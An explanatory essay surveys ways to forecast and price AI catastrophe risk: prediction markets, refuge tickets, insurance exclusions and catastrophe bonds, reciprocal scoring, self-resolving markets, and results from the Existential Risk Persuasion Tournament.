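*The curve of AI death*, a forum post, introduces Manifold markets on AI death tolls of different sizes. Its author expects the tolls to follow some kind of power law, perhaps with more extreme events than usual. He doubts that people who predict a few small accidents followed by everyone's death know enough to justify such a large departure from a power law. But both sides could agree about every small accident, so the contracts that pay out would not show who was right.

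He also had trouble deciding which deaths to count. One user asked about a laboratory that uses AI to design a virus, which then escapes and kills more than 10 million people. He replied that he would count it less if people had obviously blundered, and more if the AI's work explained why the virus was so deadly. A seller would charge more for a contract with such vague terms.

Contracts on small incidents also let one engineer cause an incident and collect the payout. When Joshua Fox discussed similar bets in *Bets on an Extreme Future*, a reader objected that gamblers already bribe and injure athletes. Others replied that anyone can short an oil company and blow up a pipeline, and that terrorists have not funded themselves this way. This reply is more convincing for wars and pandemics than for a laboratory accident that a single employee could arrange.

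Fox suggests betting on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and know more. He also lists milestones to bet on, such as a parliament debating the possibility that AI could rapidly improve itself. Winners could collect, but they would be predicting opinion, like the Manifold users who bet on the future price of Yudkowsky's market. In Fox's bet with Hanson about what kind of AI will first overtake humans, the loser owes whatever $3,000 invested in a share index fund would be worth by then, so the winner does not lose investment returns by waiting.

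### Bets on protective policy

Another proposal is to bet that governments will act, for example by passing a moratorium on data centres or signing an agreement between the United States and China. If such policies make survival more likely, someone who fears AI would win her bet in the scenarios where she has the best chance of living to use the money.

Suppose a forecaster gives a moratorium a 20% chance, and thinks humanity has a 90% chance of surviving with it and a 40% chance without it, which makes 50% overall. If she counts only money she can expect to receive while alive, a dollar in bonds is worth 50 cents to her, ignoring interest, and a contract that pays $1 if the moratorium passes is worth 20% × 90%, or 18 cents. She would therefore pay up to 18 ÷ 50, or 36 cents, for a contract on an event she thinks is 20% likely. The 36% is the probability she gives to the moratorium passing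 if humanity survives.

A forecaster can trade with anyone who thinks a moratorium has a 20% chance of passing, whatever they believe about extinction. This is an advantage over upfront bets, which need a lender who trusts her to repay years later.

Her purchases also distort the price. If many buyers share her fears, the contract might trade at 30 cents even though everyone puts the moratorium's chance at 20%, and journalists would report that the moratorium was gaining support. Outsiders could infer the traders' fear from the extra 10 cents only if they knew from another source that the true chance was 20%.

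The bet also gives the people who sell to her a reason to block the policy. If she spends $100 on contracts at 25 cents, the sellers put up $300 and win her $100 if the moratorium fails. An opponent of the moratorium could sell to her and then lobby against it. She also has a reason to campaign for it, since she would win $300 if it passes, but she cannot spend the $100 on the campaign while it is locked up in the bet.

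Critics of the proposal add that she might not know which side of the bet to take. If she wants money to reduce the danger, it may be of little use once an excellent law has passed, or if no law has any prospect of passing. It would help most after a weak law passes or a bill narrowly fails. A contract on a moratorium by 2030 would also cost her four years' interest.

### Tickets to a refuge

In Overcoming Bias' *Refuge Markets*, Hanson proposed tickets to a shelter as something people could trade now that "remains valuable as close as possible to the end". He imagined a mine stocked with years of food and power, where forty expert hunter-gatherers or farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs would live. Staff would open it every six months for supplies and new residents. A ticket would give its owner one of the amateur places for a stated period.

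Interest rates and local incomes would also affect the price of a refuge ticket. In Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson therefore adds an equally plain resort next to each refuge. The same factors affect the price of a resort ticket, but the resort offers little protection. The number of resort tickets people will trade for one refuge ticket then indicates how much they fear a disaster.

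Suppose a month in either place is worth $1,000 to a buyer in normal times. She thinks there is a 0.1% chance of a disaster that month, and she would value a place in the refuge at $1 million if one struck. She would pay $1,000 + 0.1% × $1 million, or $2,000, for a refuge ticket, so the ratio is 2. If she thinks she has only an even chance of arriving in time and getting in, she would pay $1,500. An outsider who saw a ratio of 1.5 could not tell whether buyers thought a disaster unlikely or the refuge hard to reach.

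One of Hanson's readers expected the powerful to confiscate the tickets. Hanson's 2007 chapter gives reasons to take this seriously. In a severe crisis, a judge who would normally refuse a bribe may accept one to save his life, and people may stop trusting banks and paper money. His reply is that a comparison between policies would still work. Suppose the ratio is 1.5 on tickets that are valid only if a government starts a climate engineering programme, and 1.2 on tickets that are valid only if it doesn't. The premium for safety is 0.5 in one case and 0.2 in the other, so traders think disaster is 2.5 times as likely with the programme, as long as the chance of getting in is the same in both cases. (Governments might also start such a programme because the climate was already in trouble, and the ratio would then be higher even if the programme did no harm.)

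A refuge ticket can be valuable in a social collapse, when a winning contract may be worthless. But Fox notes that a ticket helps only in disasters where shelters work, people have time to reach them, and others still honour tickets. It would not help against an AI that hunts down survivors. Armstrong's complaint also still applies, since people who think a disaster is impossible lose nothing by selling tickets until one happens.

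Hanson accepts that someone would have to subsidise the scheme. He cites a $2 million shelter that could support 36 people for four years, or just under $14,000 per person per year.

### Insurance and catastrophe bonds

Insurers are forecasters who earn money by pricing the risk of disasters well. But they may not be able to pay if many customers claim at once. Suppose an insurer with $10 billion sells 1,000 firms $100 million of cover each against AI failures, and each firm has a 1% chance of a failure this year. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $1 billion. If a fault in one widely used model hits 300 of the firms at once, it owes $30 billion and can pay only a third of each claim. This is a realistic worry because AI deployments rely on so few suppliers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply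 the models behind more than 80% of them.

Trout and colleagues found that most AI risk falls under policies that don't mention AI, so insurers have charged nothing for it. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that there is still no clear standard for when such policies pay. Insurers have begun to exclude the risk rather than charge for it. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording, released three clauses that exclude harm from generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content). Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reports that the broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation from general liability policies.

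By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and two other large insurers had applied to use these clauses or their own versions, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). By the middle of the year, a review found 2,369 AI exclusions in force across 49 states. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies.

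Some insurers sell explicit AI cover, which Trout and colleagues describe as early and inconsistent. They think policies worth billions of dollars are possible by 2030 if insurers share data and standards. For the collapse of critical infrastructure or the loss of control over an AI, they expect insurers to need help from governments or purpose-built institutions. Without cover, there is no premium from which to infer the risk. The exclusions are weak evidence of fear, because insurers also exclude risks they can't estimate.

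Catastrophe bonds avoid the problem of the bankrupt insurer by collecting the money in advance. Insurers first issued them in the 1990s, after Hurricane Andrew and other disasters had bankrupted some of them, according to the World Economic Forum (2025). Investors give their money to a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets, and the insurer pays them yearly interest, called a coupon. If a specified disaster happens, the entity uses some or all of the money to pay for the damage. Otherwise, the investors get it back.

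AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue catastrophe bonds. The trigger could be a court award, a measurable event such as an AI gaining unauthorised access to resources, or total losses across the industry. Court awards are accurate but slow. A measurable event allows a quick payout, but someone has to choose in advance an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe.

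The article estimates that investors would lose about 2% of their money a year on average but demand a coupon of 10% to 14%, because nobody knows the true risk. Reading a 12% coupon as the yearly chance of losing everything would therefore overstate that chance sixfold. Correcting for this would require knowing how much extra investors demand for uncertainty, which has varied widely on other catastrophe bonds. AI disasters would probably also hurt AI shares, so investors who held both the bonds and the shares might demand an even higher coupon.

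If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the coupons would support between $350 million and $500 million of cover. Trout and colleagues consider an AI catastrophe with $100 billion in direct damage, and $500 million would cover 0.5% of that. The article suggests that if the bonds failed to sell, it would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers assumed. It could equally mean that investors distrusted the trigger.

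A catastrophe bond could pay after an AI-run attack on a power grid, but not after extinction or social collapse. A reader of AI Frontiers objected that in the disasters people fear most "there will be no courts, no measurement, no industry". The existing market does not yet help forecasters. The bonds described in ProgramBusiness' *Insurers Turn to Catastrophe Bonds to Expand Data Center Risk Coverage* would protect lenders against fires, floods and lost chips at data centres, regardless of what the AI inside them did.

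Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that governments insure the AI risks that nobody else can and charge developers a fee in advance, based on how dangerous their systems are. Developers would then have a reason to be careful even about a disaster that left nobody to sue them. The government would set the fees by surveying experts, so it would need a way to reward experts for accuracy before anyone knows the outcome.

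### Scoring forecasters against one another

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a way to pay forecasters without waiting for the outcome. An organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer she gets. If she expects the other group to work hard and judge well, her best guess about their answer is her own best guess about the truth. She is paid within weeks, even if the question is about 2100.

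Rewarding forecasters for agreeing can lead them all to settle on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Each answer is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. If everyone knows that Anna always does the work, Bob and Charlie must do it too if they want the prize. This solution assumes that people who work hard will reach the same answer.

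A forecaster may also ignore evidence that she thinks the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues answer that large groups rarely miss much evidence. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a foreign-language article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

They tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who forecast ten things for the end of that month, including COVID cases, share prices and the weather. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, and another for prizes for predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. A control group got prizes by lottery. The table shows each group's median error.

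| Group | People | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lottery | 433 | −0.34 |
| Prizes for predicting superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 |

Predicting the superforecasters' answers worked as well as trying to predict the truth, although it did slightly worse on a second measure that scored the whole range of each forecast. The result is encouraging, but the superforecasters were more accurate than the people predicting them, so the experiment doesn't show what happens if the superforecasters are wrong.

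Suppose a forecaster believes that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, but expects the other group's median to be 0.4%. She earns most by writing 0.4%, so the organiser would see agreement where there was none. The same problem would arise if the other group were too pessimistic. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, still recommend the method for such questions. They argue that even modest improvements in forecasts, limited to the next one to five years, could save a huge number of lives on average.

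### Markets that settle on their own last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a prediction market that pays people according to its last forecast instead of the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts, and give their own. After each one, the market closes with some small probability. The organiser then scores each person by how much she improved on the forecast before hers, treating the final forecast as if it were the truth:

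payment = r × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − r) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

- p is the previous forecast.
- q is her forecast.
- r is the final forecast.

Suppose the previous forecast is 5%, a forecaster says 10%, and each unit of score is worth $100. If the final forecast is 12%, she earns $3.56. If it is 5%, she loses $1.67.

The last forecaster has seen the most information, so her forecast is the best available substitute for the true outcome when scoring the others. Someone who forecasts just before her could profit by misleading her, so the last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead of being paid by score. Earlier forecasters have little influence on her because the evidence that later forecasters bring outweighs a false report. If the organiser wants an average of 40 scored forecasters and ten on flat fees, the market should have a 2% chance of closing after each forecast.

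Srinivasan and colleagues prove that under their assumptions nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. Forecasters could also agree to repeat the same number regardless of what they know. No forecast would then improve on the one before it, so they would all earn zero, which is less than honest forecasters earn on average.

This protects against laziness but does little against a sincere mistake that everyone shares. The proof requires that people start with the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen, and that each person's evidence is independent once the truth is given. Neither condition holds for AI extinction. Yudkowsky and Caplan have read many of the same arguments and draw opposite conclusions. Ten forecasters who rely on the same essay supply only one piece of evidence. If the essay is wrong, the final forecast will be wrong too, and someone who noticed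 the mistake early would lose money for saying so.

There is little practical evidence on self-resolving markets, which pay traders based on the market's own prices instead of real outcomes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. The repeats took far longer than planned, so the organisers paid traders based on the final prices. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly, but this doesn't support self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected real outcomes to settle their bets. The review compares a self-resolving market to a bubble with no underlying value and finds no other reason to expect it to work.

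### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to get careful forecasts of extinction took place from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Each group of superforecasters then joined a group of experts to debate and forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

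The median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap.

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, its report on them, shows that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened.

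| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Scores reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Scores reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Scores reached on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

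Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should have given the experts about 79% of her trust on AI progress after the Olympiad result alone, since 8.6 ÷ (8.6 + 2.3) is 0.79. Trusting the experts more on extinction would also require assuming that accuracy about AI progress carries over to extinction. Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green technology. Across participants, accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

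Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much better than a typical individual's and perhaps slightly better than assuming no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

Some participants criticised the tournament in comments on Astral Codex Ten. One, whom the organisers had apparently counted as a superforecaster, said that only about a third of his group joined the discussion. Another thought most of those who feared AI had only a surface understanding of how it works. A biology expert wrote that there were too many questions, and that on AI "I just went with what everyone else was predicting". These are a few people's recollections, but the biology expert described the kind of copying that worries critics of scoring without outcomes. If many participants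 did the same, the medians reflect fewer than 169 independent opinions.

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The institute also hopes to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction, although it can score forecasters only if they survive.
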